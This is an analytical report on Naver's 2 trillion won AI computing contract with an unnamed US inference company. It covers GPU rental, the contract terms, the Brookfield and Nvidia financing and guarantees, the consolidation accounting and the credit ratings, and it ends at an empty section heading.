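# Naver's $1.5 billion AI computing contract with a US customer

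## Naver, rented AI computing and the November 2026 contract

On 12 November 2026 the South Korean internet company Naver announced a contract worth about 2 trillion won ($1.5 billion) to supply AI computing to a US company that runs AI models for other businesses. Chief executive Choi Soo-yeon announced the deal on Naver's third-quarter earnings call. The customer's name is not public. According to The Korea Times' *Naver clinches $1.5 bil. AI computing deal with US firm*, the US company is the first customer of a business Naver is building with Brookfield, a Canadian asset manager, and the US chipmaker Nvidia.

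### Naver and Naver Cloud

Naver, founded in 1999, runs South Korea's leading search engine and also has shopping, payments, cloud and robotics businesses. Naver (2026) reported sales of 12.04 trillion won ($8.18 billion) for 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, a little over half of its revenue came from its platform business, mainly advertising and shopping. About 14 percent came from financial services, and the rest came from a global division that includes the second-hand marketplaces Wallapop and Poshmark.

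Most of this needs little equipment relative to sales. In shopping, for instance, Naver has traditionally run a marketplace where independent merchants sell and outside logistics firms deliver. Its main rival, Coupang, built its own delivery network, according to The Korea Times' *Naver to invest $743 mil. in logistics amid intensifying Coupang rivalry* (2026). Renting out computing needs much more equipment, and somebody has to pay for it before the first sale.

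Naver's subsidiary Naver Cloud will run the new business. It operates the servers behind Naver's own services and sells computing to outsiders through a public cloud, on which many customers share the same infrastructure. It also builds private clouds for single institutions, including South Korea's central bank, and sells a workplace messaging service called Line Works. The outside business has been small so far. ZDNet Korea's *네이버 엔터프라이즈 부문 매출 3.8%↑…GPUaaS·글로벌 확장 '가속'* (2025) reported that the enterprise division's revenue was 150 billion won in the third quarter of 2025, about 600 billion won a year at that pace.

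The new contract would bring in an average of 400 to 500 billion won a year over its term of four to five years. That is only 3 to 4 percent of Naver's total sales in 2025, but at least two thirds of what the whole enterprise division was earning, and it comes from one customer.

### How renting GPUs works

Most AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations at the same time. A company that needs thousands of GPUs can buy and house them, or it can rent them. GPU-as-a-service means renting working GPUs over a network.

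The provider, or a company that finances it, first orders the GPUs, which arrive built into servers or whole racks. The provider also needs a building with enough electricity and cooling. It can use its own building or rent space, power and cooling in someone else's data center, which is called colocation. Technicians then install the racks, connect the cooling and cable the GPUs together so they can work on one job as a cluster.

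Testing comes next and matters because a site with only enough power to meet the equipment's specifications can fail on its first large job. Kim Byung-jun, a director at Naver Cloud, told 한 (2026), in *네이버클라우드 "아시아 대표 AI 팩토리 기업 도약…글로벌 공략 박차"*, that when all the GPUs in a cluster start work together, their momentary power draw can reach 1.5 to 2 times the specified figure. Naver's finance chief, Kim Hee-chul, puts the gap between installation and the start of service at two to three months, according to Observer's *Can Naver Chair Lee Hae-jin Take On Google and Microsoft* (2026). The equipment earns no revenue during that period.

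Once the cluster works, the provider assigns the customer a block of machines, separates it from those of other tenants and hands over access. The customer loads its own software and models and sends work to the machines remotely. The provider handles power, cooling, the network and broken parts, and the customer decides what runs on the GPUs.

Ordinary cloud services have rented out GPUs for years, but in small lots. Kim Byung-jun described the usual order as tens or hundreds of GPUs, whereas orders in the new business start at 1,000 and now involve thousands or tens of thousands. Nvidia's marketing term for a GPU data center on this scale is "AI factory", which Naver has adopted. The data center is likened to a factory because it takes in electricity and data and produces tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Nvidia (2026) uses the term for both training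 and inference.

### Training and inference

Developers create a model through training, in which software runs very large amounts of data through the model and repeatedly adjusts its billions of internal numbers to reduce its errors. The GPUs have to exchange results at every step, so a big training job needs thousands of them close together on a very fast network, and one faulty machine can delay all the others. The job ends when the developer decides to stop.

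Inference means using the finished model to answer requests, without changing the numbers inside it. A single request needs only one GPU, or one server or rack if the model is very large, so an operator can spread the work over several sites and add machines in smaller lots. Delays matter more than in training because people are waiting for the answers, and the load rises and falls with users' daily activity. The work continues for as long as anyone wants the service.

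Naver's customer is an inference company, which runs models for other businesses and typically charges by the token. If it rents its GPUs at a fixed rate for several years, its largest cost stays the same while its income varies with how many tokens it sells and at what price. Its ability to pay Naver in 2030, for example, depends on whether that income still covers the cost.

Kim Yu-won, Naver Cloud's chief executive, said in June that the industry was moving from building models to "AI factories" centered on inference (서, 2026, *네이버, 엔비디아와 손잡고 '글로벌 AI 팩토리' 전선 합류*). He was presenting Naver Cloud's plan to build AI factories with Nvidia, so he had a reason to promote the idea, but the first contract fits his description.

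### Megawatts and GPU-hours

The industry measures a data center's size in megawatts (MW), a unit of power, because electricity and cooling limit how many GPUs a building can hold. A new grid connection can take years, while a new generation of chips is released every year or two. A provider can therefore plan for 200 MW in 2028 before it knows exactly which GPUs it will install.

*네이버클라우드, "2030년 AI 팩토리 GW급 확대⋯2027년 55MW 가동"* (최, 2026) reports power and space figures that Naver Cloud engineers gave at a briefing in November. A rack in one of the company's older server rooms draws less than 10 kilowatts, while a rack of Vera Rubin, the newer of the two Nvidia generations in the contract, draws more than 200. A room with 1,008 GPUs needs about 3.3 to 4 MW, which is 250 to 305 GPUs per megawatt. Floor area would be a poorer measure of GPU capacity because it depends heavily on cooling. The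 same 1,008 GPUs fit into about 150 square meters with cooling liquid piped directly to the chips, but would take about 860 with air cooling.

When companies give a site's capacity in megawatts, some count only the power that reaches the computing equipment, while others count everything the building draws, including cooling. Two "20 MW" sites can therefore hold quite different numbers of GPUs.

Megawatts also don't show how much computing the customer gets for its money, so providers usually charge per GPU-hour, the use of one GPU for one hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so the room with 1,008 GPUs could supply at most about 8.8 million GPU-hours a year. Customers can use the price per GPU-hour to compare a weekend's rental with a five-year contract, provided the chips are the same, since a newer GPU does more work in an hour.

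In a large contract, the customer normally reserves a block of machines and pays for it around the clock. The price per GPU-hour is the total payment divided by all the hours reserved, including idle ones. A customer that keeps its GPUs busy 80 percent of the time therefore pays 25 percent more per useful hour than the contract's hourly price.

### Neoclouds, and why they sell before they build

A neocloud is a cloud company that mainly rents out GPUs for AI. The best-known are CoreWeave in the United States and Nebius in Europe. CoreWeave and another neocloud, Iren, started out in cryptocurrency mining, and close ties with Nvidia gave these firms a steady supply of new chips, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *네이버, ‘AI 팩토리’ 신사업 본격화*. They now lease computing for years at a time to developers such as OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also rent out GPUs, but as part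 of a much wider range of cloud services. Naver Cloud is a hybrid because it also has a general cloud and a large parent company, but Kim Byung-jun names CoreWeave and Nebius as its models and wants it to hold the same position in Asia.

The business requires a lot of capital. Kyunghyang Shinmun cited an estimate of $50 billion to $60 billion for one gigawatt (1,000 MW), six or seven times Naver's annual sales. Naver has budgeted $10 billion for the first 200 MW, or $50 million per megawatt, which is in line with the lower figure.

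GPUs are the most expensive part, and they age quickly. Companies generally assume that a GPU lasts five or six years, but the investor Michael Burry has argued that its real economic life is two or three. CoreWeave answered that customers had renewed contracts for H100 chips from 2022 at 95 percent of the original price. That is decent evidence that old GPUs keep their value while computing is scarce, but little evidence of what they would fetch in a glut. A GPU loses a fifth of its cost every year if it lasts five years, and two fifths if it lasts two and a half, whether or not anybody rents it.

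A provider that builds first and looks for customers afterwards bears all of this risk, so CoreWeave signs long contracts before it builds. Each contract fixes the income for most of the hardware's useful life, and lenders will lend against it. The customer gives up flexibility in return for computing that might otherwise go to a competitor, usually at a lower hourly rate than short rentals. Naver set out to do the same. In August, Choi told analysts that the company would line up customers for the first capacity in advance, 정 reported in *AI에 승부 건 네이버…내년 AI 팩토리 매출 본격화*.

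Selling early carries risks. Few companies can commit to contracts of this size, so a neocloud can end up dependent on one or two of them. Microsoft accounted for 62 percent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024. The provider also promises machines it may not yet have. Kim Byung-jun said that some neoclouds look for GPUs and a data center only after signing a customer, and then miss the delivery date. He was talking about competitors, but any provider that sells in this order, including Naver, runs the same risk.

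### What a computing contract usually fixes

Naver has disclosed the contract's approximate capacity (20 MW), its term and the year supply begins (2027). The other clauses are not public, but contracts of this kind tend to follow a common pattern. The undisclosed clauses determine how firm a headline figure such as 2 trillion won is.

The capacity clause lists the number and model of the GPUs, or the megawatts, along with the associated network and storage. Large orders often arrive in batches, each with its own start date. The customer commonly tests a batch before accepting it. Payment begins on acceptance, so the provider earns nothing from hardware that is installed but not yet working properly. If a batch is late, the provider may owe the customer a credit, and after a long enough delay the customer may be free to cancel.

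The contract term also often starts at acceptance, so a late start postpones the provider's revenue without reducing it. If the contract has a fixed end date, the provider loses a month of revenue for each month of delay.

Many providers ask for a prepayment, which the customer later deducts from its bills. The prepayment helps pay for the equipment and reduces the provider's loss if the customer fails. A take-or-pay clause is more important, because it obliges the customer to pay for the reserved capacity whether or not it uses it. The customer then owes the contract's total value as long as the provider delivers. Without this clause, the total is closer to an estimate of future use. Even a strict take-or-pay clause protects the provider only if the customer can afford to pay.

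Service levels set the share of time the machines must be available and how quickly the provider must react to faults. Naver Cloud aims to give a first response within five minutes. A provider that misses the agreed level normally owes the customer credits, which reduce its revenue. The termination clause usually lets the customer leave after a serious breach or a long outage, and lets the provider cut off a customer that does not pay. Some contracts also let the customer leave without cause for a fee. If that fee is low, the take-or-pay clause protects the provider far less than it appears to.

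### Timeline

*Naver Unveils Blueprint for AI Factory* (Lee, 2026) gives the June and August dates. Asia Today's *네이버, 엔비디아 10억달러 투자 유치…AI 인프라 승부수* reports the July signing, and Observer reports the later steps.

- **8 June 2026:** Naver and Nvidia announce their plan for AI factories, starting at 55 MW.
- **24–27 July:** Naver signs an investment agreement with Nvidia and a preliminary one with Brookfield, and discloses them.
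- **3 August:** Naver sets out the draft structure of the 200 MW project in a regulatory filing.
- **27 October:** Brookfield agrees to put up to $9 billion into chips and data centers.
- **6 November:** Nvidia pays $1 billion for 4.13 percent of Naver.
- **12 November:** Naver announces the contract with the US inference company.

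## What Naver told investors about the contract

On the earnings call of 12 November, Choi Soo-yeon left finance chief Kim Hee-chul to give most of the contract's numbers. Naver also issued a press release that day with a shorter statement from Choi. Naver's managers speak Korean on these calls and an interpreter translates, as *Q4 FY2025 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) shows for the February call. English quotations are therefore translations, and one of the disagreements between news reports arises from a single Korean phrase.

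### The terms Naver stated

According to iNews24's 정 (2026), in *네이버 "2조원 규모 AI 인프라 계약⋯물류 자회사 설립, 배송 경쟁력 강화*, Choi said Naver had signed a contract with a US AI inference company for about 2 trillion won of computing services, including next-generation GPUs. She added that Naver had finished securing customers for the initial volume in 2027. Kim then gave the size of the order in megawatts. Accounts of the call by Newspim's 정 (2026) and in Observer give the contract's length and hardware.

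| Term | What Naver stated | Who stated it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | A US AI inference company | Choi |
| Total value | About 2 trillion won | Choi and Kim |
| Capacity | About 20 MW | Kim |
| Length | Four to five years, depending on the chip | Kim, according to Observer; Newspim's 정 quotes Choi giving the same range for revenue |
| Hardware | B300 and Vera Rubin | Observer names no speaker; Choi spoke of "next-generation GPUs" |
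| First supply | 2027 | The Korea Times names no speaker |
| Revenue | Spread over the four to five years, with commercial service starting in the first half of 2027 | Choi |

The 2 trillion won covers the whole term, so Naver will book little of it in the first year. For example, if all 20 MW went into service on 1 July 2027 and ran for four and a half years, Naver would book about 220 billion won in 2027, or 11 percent of the total. A staggered start would lower that figure. It is unclear from accounts of the call which chip has the four-year term and which the five-year term, or whether both start on the same day. If Vera Rubin starts later than the B300, the last payment could come more than five years after the first.

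### What Naver withheld, and what the reports leave out

Naver has not named the customer, and Kim declined to give a unit price. Naver has an ordinary commercial reason to withhold the price, because it still has about 180 MW to sell and every later customer would treat a published price as the most it should pay. Kim's silence therefore doesn't indicate whether the price is good or poor. The missing name limits outside analysis more, because without it nobody can look up the customer's finances.

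The accounts of the call also leave out the following terms. It is unclear whether Naver refused to discuss them or nobody asked.

- The number of GPUs, and how the 20 MW divides between B300 and Vera Rubin.
- The site.
- The start date within 2027.
- Any prepayment.
- Any take-or-pay clause.
- When either side may terminate, and at what cost.
- Credit support, meaning a deposit, bank guarantee or parent company's promise that would pay Naver if the customer could not.
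- The currency of payment.

The first machines will probably run at GAK Sejong, Naver's data center in the city of Sejong, because NVIDIA placed the initial 55 MW there in July. But Choi also said Naver had signed for more data center capacity than its 2028 target requires, so it could put some of this customer's machines elsewhere.

The termination clause could have the largest effect on how much of the headline figure Naver can count on. If the customer could leave after a year for a fee equal to three months' payments, Naver could count on five quarters of income, or 500 to 625 billion won at the contract's average rate. With a strict take-or-pay clause and no early exit, it could count on the full 2 trillion won, provided the customer stayed solvent. Choi's announcement is consistent with either contract.

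The exchange rate matters less, but the US customer may well pay in dollars, in which case the contract's value in won will move with the rate. Kyunghyang Shinmun converted dollars at roughly 1,460 won in July, whereas Korea JoongAng Daily's *Naver operating profit down over 20% in Q3* used about 1,335 in November. At those rates, $1.5 billion is about 2.19 trillion won and 2 trillion won, respectively. A stronger won would also reduce, in won, any costs that Naver pays in dollars, so its profit would probably move less than its revenue.

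### Was the first capacity sold out?

The contract covers about 20 MW, only part of the capacity Naver planned to open first, although Choi's remark about the initial volume could suggest otherwise. On the August call, Choi said the business would start with 55 MW in the first half of 2027 and reach 100 MW by the end of that year, iNews24 reported. The contract accounts for 36 percent of the first figure and 20 percent of the second. Naver Cloud repeated the 55 MW target at its briefing in late November, 최 reported, so the company had not cut its plan to match the order.

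Signed but unannounced contracts seem unlikely to fill the gap, given what management said about the rest of the project. Newspim's 정 reports that Naver was discussing the remaining 180 MW or so with at least ten companies, and 180 is 200 minus 20. If Naver had already sold another 35 MW, or set it aside for its own services, only about 145 MW would have been left.

More likely, "initial volume" means the first batch of machines, and this customer has taken all of it. If so, the remark would be true but would add almost nothing to the news of the contract, and some 35 MW of the capacity due by mid-2027 would have had no announced buyer in November.

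The number of customers is also unclear in some English reports. In Naver's press release, which Newspim's 정 (2026) quotes in Korean, Choi said the company had secured its *chogi gogaek*, which can mean "initial customer" or "initial customers" because Korean does not have to mark the plural. The Yonhap news agency chose "customers" in the English text that Korea JoongAng Daily carried. One customer is the better reading, because Kim called the deal the first contract and UA.News' *Naver signs $1.5 billion AI computing contract*, a summary of a Korea Herald report, says Choi described the US company as the project's first client.

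### Two errors in the coverage

The same Yonhap text put the first AI factory revenue in "the upcoming quarter", which would normally mean October to December 2026 for a company reporting its third quarter. Two Korean reports on the results, by Newspim's 정 and by iNews24's 정 (2026), in *네이버, 3분기 매출 3조4724억원⋯AI·콘텐츠 투자에 영업익 4513억원 [종합]*, give the first half of 2027, as Choi did on the call and in August. Since Naver does not plan to open the first 55 MW until 2027, the Yonhap date is almost certainly a mistake. Anyone who relied on it would wrongly conclude that the project was late when the revenue did not appear in the fourth-quarter results.

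The other error concerns the customer. Newspim's report on the call opens with an AI-generated summary saying that Naver had signed the 2 trillion won supply contract with Brookfield. A notice under the summary warns that it may be inaccurate, and the article itself correctly describes the customer as a US inference company. The software may have misread a later sentence in the article, which calls the deal the first supply contract of the project Naver is pursuing with Brookfield.

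Brookfield is easy to mistake for the customer because Naver signed a large agreement with it sixteen days earlier. *네이버, 브룩필드와 90억달러 AI 인프라 계약…AI 팩토리 본격 추진* (변, 2026) describes that agreement, under which Brookfield sets up a company to buy the GPUs and data centers. Naver Cloud pays this company to use the equipment, and the US customer pays Naver for computing. Treating Brookfield as the customer would confuse the project's financier with its source of revenue and make the project appear to have no outside demand.

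### What an earnings call can establish

South Korea's Capital Markets Act prohibits false statements about important matters in connection with securities trading. Executives of a listed company who break this rule when they talk to investors can face criminal penalties. How much this protects investors depends on the kind of statement.

Choi's and Kim's statements are most reliable on simple facts that somebody could later check, so it is fairly safe to accept that the contract exists and that its value and size are roughly as they described. Inventing a contract or its value would be reckless, particularly for a company that had taken $1 billion from Nvidia six days before. Brookfield is also paying for the equipment, so it has good reason to ask who will use it.

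The law constrains forecasts much less. Kim's expectation of an operating profit in 2027 and the opening date could both turn out wrong without his having misled anyone. An adjective such as "meaningful" is even safer for the speaker, because nobody can prove it false.

Executives also choose what to mention. Choi and Kim could leave out an early exit right, for example, without saying anything false. They had a motive to present the deal favorably because they announced it alongside a 20.9 percent fall in quarterly operating profit. Omissions can also break the law if they make a statement misleading, but an outsider who hasn't seen the contract can't tell whether it contains unfavorable terms.

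At the start of the February call, Naver's investor relations officer warned that the results were unaudited and could change, according to *Q4 FY2025 · Earnings Call Transcript*. Revenue from the new contract is even further from being audited, because there will be none until service begins in 2027.

### Does the contract confirm demand and viability?

Choi told investors that the contract "confirms actual market demand and the initial commercial viability" of the business, in The Korea Times's translation. Newspim's *엔비디아 1.5조 투자 뜯어보니…네이버 AI팩토리 '10조 금융' 구조 드러났다* had reported in August that Naver regarded finding outside customers as the main task still ahead. The company planned to prove that the business was viable and profitable by quickly signing supply contracts with the firms it was talking to.

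By that standard, Naver had made a start by November, having signed one firm for a tenth of the first phase. Choi's sentence is also more cautious than the August plan, because it leaves out profitability and mentions only "initial" viability.

She has a reasonable case on demand. A signed contract is much better evidence than a list of companies in talks, because the customer has agreed to a price and committed money it could have spent elsewhere. The customer is also American and could presumably have looked for computing closer to home, so Naver's offer must have had some advantage, perhaps an earlier delivery date or a lower price. If the customer came for speed, Naver can expect to sell the next block of capacity on similar terms while chips and suitable buildings stay scarce. If it came for a discount, which new suppliers sometimes give their first customer, the contract is weaker evidence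 of what others will pay. Nobody outside the deal can tell which it was without knowing the unit price.

Viability is harder to support because it depends on costs as well as sales. Naver Cloud has to pay the Brookfield-funded company for the equipment, and somebody has to pay for electricity, buildings and staff. The 2 trillion won is revenue before these costs, so a provider could still lose money on contracts of this size. Newspim quotes Choi as saying that operating profit from the 20 MW would grow after all costs, but that is a forecast, and Naver has not published the calculation behind it.

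The contract would protect Naver from a fall in computing rental prices on these 20 MW for four to five years, if the price is fixed and the customer cannot leave early. Kyunghyang Shinmun warned in July that rich technology companies might enter the rental business and push prices down, and noted that Meta was already considering renting out some of its own computing. The contract would not protect the capacity that Naver has yet to sell, or the B300s and Vera Rubins once the contract ends and Naver has to find a new user for them.

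Two days after the call, 이 (2026) reported in *2조원 AI 계약 따낸 네이버···젠슨 황 사임에 협력 향방 주목* that brokerages expected AI factory sales to grow in 2027 but still considered additional customers important. On 16 November, The Korea Times' *Naver shares slide on weak earnings, Nvidia leadership uncertainty* (2026) described investors as still looking for evidence that the spending on AI data centers could produce profits. This caution seems justified, because Choi's evidence supports only the claim that one US company wants about 20 MW of Naver's computing on terms Naver was willing to accept.

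The contract's length raises further doubt about the viability claim. Naver has guaranteed its subsidiary's payments to the Brookfield-funded company for up to eight years, according to Observer, but this customer has signed for only four or five. If the guarantee runs the full eight years, Naver will need three or four more years of income from the same equipment or its replacement, and the contract does not identify a source for that income.

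## What the filings show about who owns the chips and who bears the risk

Naver has disclosed more about the financing of its computing business than about its first customer. Its filings from June to October 2026 show who buys the equipment and what Naver promises in return, but they are much less clear about how the parties would share a loss.

### From the customer to Brookfield

The company that Brookfield is setting up, provisionally called Asset Co., will own the data center equipment and the GPUs that the US customer uses, rather than Naver. Naver Cloud will resell the computing under the October agreement. In September, The Korea Times' *Naver chairman meets Brookfield CEO, discusses AI data center business* (2026) still described a plan for a new Naver subsidiary to do this.

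The customer's money then moves as follows:

1. The customer pays Naver Cloud for computing.
2. Naver Cloud pays Asset Co. a usage fee. It also has to cover running costs such as staff and electricity.
3. The fee provides the money to repay the banks that lent for the equipment.
4. Brookfield receives what is left of the fee as the return on its investment.
5. Naver Cloud keeps what is left of the customer's payment after the fee and running costs.

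Korea JoongAng Daily describes Naver Cloud's profit as the difference between what customers pay and what Brookfield receives. That leaves out running costs, which could be large for machines that use 20 MW around the clock.

Asset Co. buys the GPUs, either directly from Nvidia or through a server maker. The payment terms are not public, but chipmakers normally collect payment around delivery. If that happened here, Nvidia would have been paid long before anyone knew whether the customer could keep paying until 2031.

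Banks will provide most of the purchase money. KB Kookmin Bank is arranging a loan of about 10.7 trillion won, or 85 percent of the total project cost of 12.6 trillion won, according to The Korea Times' *KB Kookmin Bank to lead $9.45 bil. AI infrastructure financing* (2026). It is the largest syndicated loan (one made jointly by several institutions) ever arranged in South Korea. The lenders expect to be repaid from Asset Co.'s long-term contract to supply Naver Cloud, Newspim reported (정, in *KB국민은행, 국내 최초 GPU 파이낸싱 금융주선 확보*). They are therefore relying on Naver Cloud's fees, and only indirectly on the US customer.

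### The agreement of 27 October

Under the October agreement, Brookfield will invest up to $9 billion (about 11.9 trillion won) through Asset Co. Naver Cloud's usage fees depend on the revenue of the business, and Naver expects this to ease the burden in the early years. Naver also guarantees Naver Cloud's fee payments for up to eight years. Newspim reports that, according to Naver, the guarantee does not in itself mean any spending, which is correct as long as Naver Cloud pays the fees itself.

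The guarantee could reach 18.74 trillion won if Brookfield invests the full $9 billion, according to UA.News' *KB Kookmin mandated for $8bn loan for Naver AI project*, which summarizes a Korea Herald report. That is more than one and a half times Naver's 2025 sales.

The exposure should build up gradually because Naver can match the investment to demand (유, 2026, *18조원 지급보증 안은 네이버···AI 팩토리 고객 확보가 성패 가른다*). If the ceiling rises in proportion to capacity, the first 55 MW would account for about 5.2 trillion won and the US customer's 20 MW for about 1.9 trillion. Naver could still avoid most of the 18.74 trillion won by stopping early.

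Naver's guarantee does not cover the bank loan itself, according to UA.News and the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, in *首樁GPU融資額 南韓史上最大聯貸案*. If Asset Co. defaulted, the banks could not claim the outstanding balance from Naver under the guarantee. However, the money to repay them comes from fees that Naver does guarantee, so the guarantee protects the banks indirectly for as long as Naver Cloud owes those fees.

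### Is there a minimum fee?

Whether the contract sets a minimum fee has not been disclosed, so it is impossible to say who would lose most if the customer stopped paying.

Suppose, for illustration, that the fee is 60 percent of revenue and the customer pays 450 billion won a year. Asset Co. would receive 270 billion won and Naver Cloud would keep 180 billion won before running costs. If the customer went bankrupt and nobody replaced it, revenue and the fee would both fall to zero. Brookfield would bear the first part of Asset Co.'s loss and the banks the rest. Naver's guarantee would not help them, because Naver Cloud would owe nothing.

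If the agreement also sets a minimum of 230 billion won a year for these machines, Naver Cloud would have to pay that sum with no income from them. Naver would have to pay if its subsidiary could not. Brookfield and the banks would lose little unless Naver itself got into financial trouble.

The definition of revenue also affects who bears the loss if a customer uses the machines without paying. If the fee is based on what Naver Cloud bills, Naver Cloud owes a fee on money it never received. If the fee is based on what Naver Cloud collects, Asset Co. shares the loss.

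The fees probably include a minimum or some other fixed element. Banks would be taking an unusual risk if they financed 85 percent of the equipment against fees that could fall to zero, especially for a business with one announced customer. The size of the guarantee also suggests a fixed element. Spread evenly over eight years, 18.74 trillion won would repay Brookfield's 11.9 trillion with a return of about 11 percent a year, even if the GPUs were worthless at the end. That looks like a ceiling set to recover the whole investment, though the expected fees may be well below it.

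In July, before the agreement existed, analysts 하 and 송 (2026) of Korea Ratings, a South Korean credit rating agency, warned in *네이버의 AI Factory 사업 추진계획 및 유상증자 발표* that Naver might have to make fixed payments for the outside infrastructure regardless of how much it was used. They added that costs could arrive before revenue, because capacity opens in stages from 2027 and finding customers takes time. A revenue-linked fee would remove much of that risk if it had no minimum, but a high minimum would leave most of it in place.

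### A customer for four or five years, a guarantee for up to eight

Even if the customer pays every bill, Naver's guarantee can outlast the contract, leaving a gap of three or four years.

The guarantee ceiling gives a rough idea of the amount at stake. One tenth of it, for 20 MW, is 1.87 trillion won, or about 234 billion won a year over eight years. If Naver Cloud really owed that much each year, the figures would be:

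| | Four-year customer contract | Five-year customer contract |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's average annual payment | 500 billion won | 400 billion won |
| Annual fee at the guarantee ceiling | 234 billion won | 234 billion won |
| Years left under the guarantee | 4 | 3 |
| Fees due in those years | 937 billion won | 703 billion won |
| Share of the original annual payment needed to cover the fee | 47 percent | 59 percent |

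After the first contract, Naver would have to rent out the old GPUs for roughly 50% to 60% of what the first customer paid, plus enough to cover running costs. It could do that if old GPUs held their value as well as CoreWeave says its H100s have, but it would struggle if newer chips made B300s uneconomic to run by 2031.

According to KBRA (2026), a US credit rating agency, the central credit question in GPU financing is whether customers will still want the chips at an attractive price after the first contract ends, when the chips may well still work. Most of the sites Naver opens in 2028 will face the same question a year or so later.

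The gap could be smaller than the table suggests. "Up to eight years" is a maximum, and its starting date is not public. If the eight years began with the agreement in October 2026, they would end in October 2034. A customer contract running from mid-2027 would end in 2031 or 2032, leaving a gap of a little over two to three years. Fees could also start higher and fall as the GPUs lose value. If there is no minimum fee, renting out old machines would mainly be a problem for Brookfield and the banks.

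### Why Naver consolidates a company it does not own

Brookfield's investment vehicles will own all of Asset Co., but Naver expects to include the company in its consolidated accounts as a subsidiary, according to UA.News' *Naver finalizes up to $9 billion investment deal with Brookfield*, a summary of a Korea Herald report. Consolidated accounts present a parent and the companies it controls as a single business.

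Korean accounting standards follow the international ones, under which one company can control another without owning its shares. It has control if it has power over the activities that most affect the other's results, gains or loses as those results change, and can use its power to affect them. Asset Co.'s main activity is earning money from GPUs. Naver Cloud finds the customers and runs the machines, and Naver's profit depends on how well it does both. Naver's guarantee makes Asset Co. easier to finance but also exposes Naver to losses, which is probably one reason Naver includes Asset Co. in its accounts.

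Consolidation brings all of Asset Co.'s equipment onto Naver's balance sheet. The effect on debt depends on which company takes out the bank loan, and the reports on the loan do not identify the borrower. There are two main possibilities if the project goes ahead in full:

| Effect on Naver's consolidated accounts | Asset Co. borrows | A Brookfield company above Asset Co. borrows |
|---|---|---|
| Added assets | About 12.6 trillion won | About 12.6 trillion won |
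| Added bank debt | About 10.7 trillion won | None |
| Added non-controlling interest | About 1.9 trillion won | About 12.6 trillion won |

A non-controlling interest is the part of a consolidated company's equity that belongs to outside owners. In the right-hand column, Brookfield's company borrows from the banks and invests the money in Asset Co. as equity. Naver does not control Brookfield's company, so the loan does not appear in Naver's accounts.

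The right-hand column looks more likely. The credit rating agency S&P treats Brookfield's contribution as a non-controlling interest for accounting purposes (설, *폭락장 속 네이버 4%대 강세…S&P 신용등급 'A-' 유지*). Moody's, another rating agency, expects Brookfield to contribute up to 12.1 trillion won for GPU purchases (김, 2026, *무디스, 네이버 신용등급 ‘A3’ 유지…“AI 데이터센터 투자 부담 감내 가능*). If Asset Co. were borrowing 10.7 trillion won itself, Brookfield would need to contribute only about 1.9 trillion won.

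Naver's consolidated operating profit also overstates what its own shareholders earn from the business. The usage fee disappears from the consolidated accounts because one part of the group pays it to another. Naver instead reports depreciation, the yearly loss in the value of the GPUs. In a made-up year with revenue of 100, running costs of 20, a usage fee of 65 and depreciation of 50, Naver Cloud and Asset Co. would each earn 15, so Naver would report an operating profit of 30. Asset Co.'s half would go towards the banks' interest and Brookfield's return.

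### Does the structure spare Naver's balance sheet?

In August, Newspim's 정 described the plan as a way to build AI infrastructure without putting the capital cost directly on Naver's balance sheet, but added that the accounting would depend on the final terms. His description no longer applied to the assets once Naver expected to consolidate Asset Co., because equipment worth more than a year of Naver's sales would then appear on its balance sheet.

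The structure reduces the cash Naver has to put up. Without Brookfield and the banks, Naver would need about 12 trillion won by 2028, before most of the revenue arrives. The structure may also keep the loan out of Naver's reported debt.

Despite the accounting label, the credit rating agency S&P counts Brookfield's contribution as debt-like when it rates Naver, partly because of the guarantee. Moody's adds obligations it regards as similar to borrowing when it calculates Naver's debt. It expects this adjusted debt to peak at 2.7 times Naver's annual earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization in 2028, and to fall from 2029.

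S&P and Moody's nevertheless kept Naver's ratings at A- and A3 in November, both with stable outlooks. S&P credited Naver's ability to slow the investment if demand disappoints. It had been stricter with some other companies spending heavily on AI, cutting Oracle's rating in July and lowering the outlook on Meta's rating to negative on 30 October. The decisions on Naver are good evidence that it can carry the financial burden of the investment, but they also confirm that it bears much of that burden.

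Brookfield is paying only part of the cost. Nvidia announced that under the July plan, Naver would fund whatever Brookfield and Nvidia did not. The Korea Herald's *Naver secures Nvidia’s $1b backing for AI factory push* reported at the time that Naver had not decided how much of its own capital to put in. Naver also considered buying a minority stake in Asset Co., but Brookfield's side owns all of it under the October agreement.

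### Nvidia's role shrank between June and July

Naver's first filing on the project, on 8 June, gave Nvidia a larger role than it has now. Nvidia was to supply GPUs, help find customers worldwide, and share both revenue and business risk, according to Lee. Naver corrected the filing on 27 July, and the new version kept only Nvidia's role as GPU supplier and added Nvidia's plan to buy about $1 billion of Naver shares.

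If customers don't come, a supplier that shares the business risk loses money, while one that only sells chips has already made its profit. Korea Ratings noted the change within a day and said it would check how the final contracts divided the business risk and the work of finding customers. 정 argued in *엔비디아는 GPU 판매, 브룩필드는 이자 받고…네이버 14조원의 계산* that the deletion left Naver to find long-term customers alone.

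Naver was more hopeful in July, when it said it expected Nvidia to join Naver Cloud as a joint operator under an "AI Compute Partnership" that the two companies were still discussing, Asia Today reported. The missing promises could therefore be in a separate contract. But reports on the October agreement describe Nvidia as providing technical support and its DSX data center platform, and don't mention shared revenue or losses. Unless Naver announces such a contract, it is safer to assume that Nvidia has not agreed to share the project's losses.

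Nvidia carries some risk as a shareholder. If the project reduced Naver's value by 1 trillion won, Nvidia's stake would lose about 41 billion won, or $31 million. That is small compared with what Nvidia stands to earn from selling most of the equipment in a $10 billion project.

### Why Nvidia's stake is 4.13 percent rather than 4.5

Many reports put Nvidia's stake at about 4.5 percent, while Observer gives a final figure of 4.13 percent. The figures differ because of the exchange rate. Nvidia agreed in July to invest a fixed $1 billion at a fixed price of 204,500 won a share. At the July exchange rate, that came to 7,241,564 shares, or 4.54 percent of Naver. Newspim's 심 reported that Naver would set the final number using the rate on 3 November.

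By then the won had risen, so $1 billion bought fewer shares. At about 1,340 won to the dollar, it would buy roughly 6.56 million shares, a stake of 4.13 percent, which matches Observer's figure. Nvidia remains Naver's third-largest shareholder, behind South Korea's National Pension Service and BlackRock. Nvidia cannot sell the new shares for a year.

Nvidia also ended up paying more than the market price. 설 reported that Naver's shares were trading at 192,400 won on the afternoon of 6 November, the day Nvidia paid, about 6 percent below the price fixed in July. The difference was an accident of timing and is little indication of how highly Nvidia values the project.

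### Is the financing circular?

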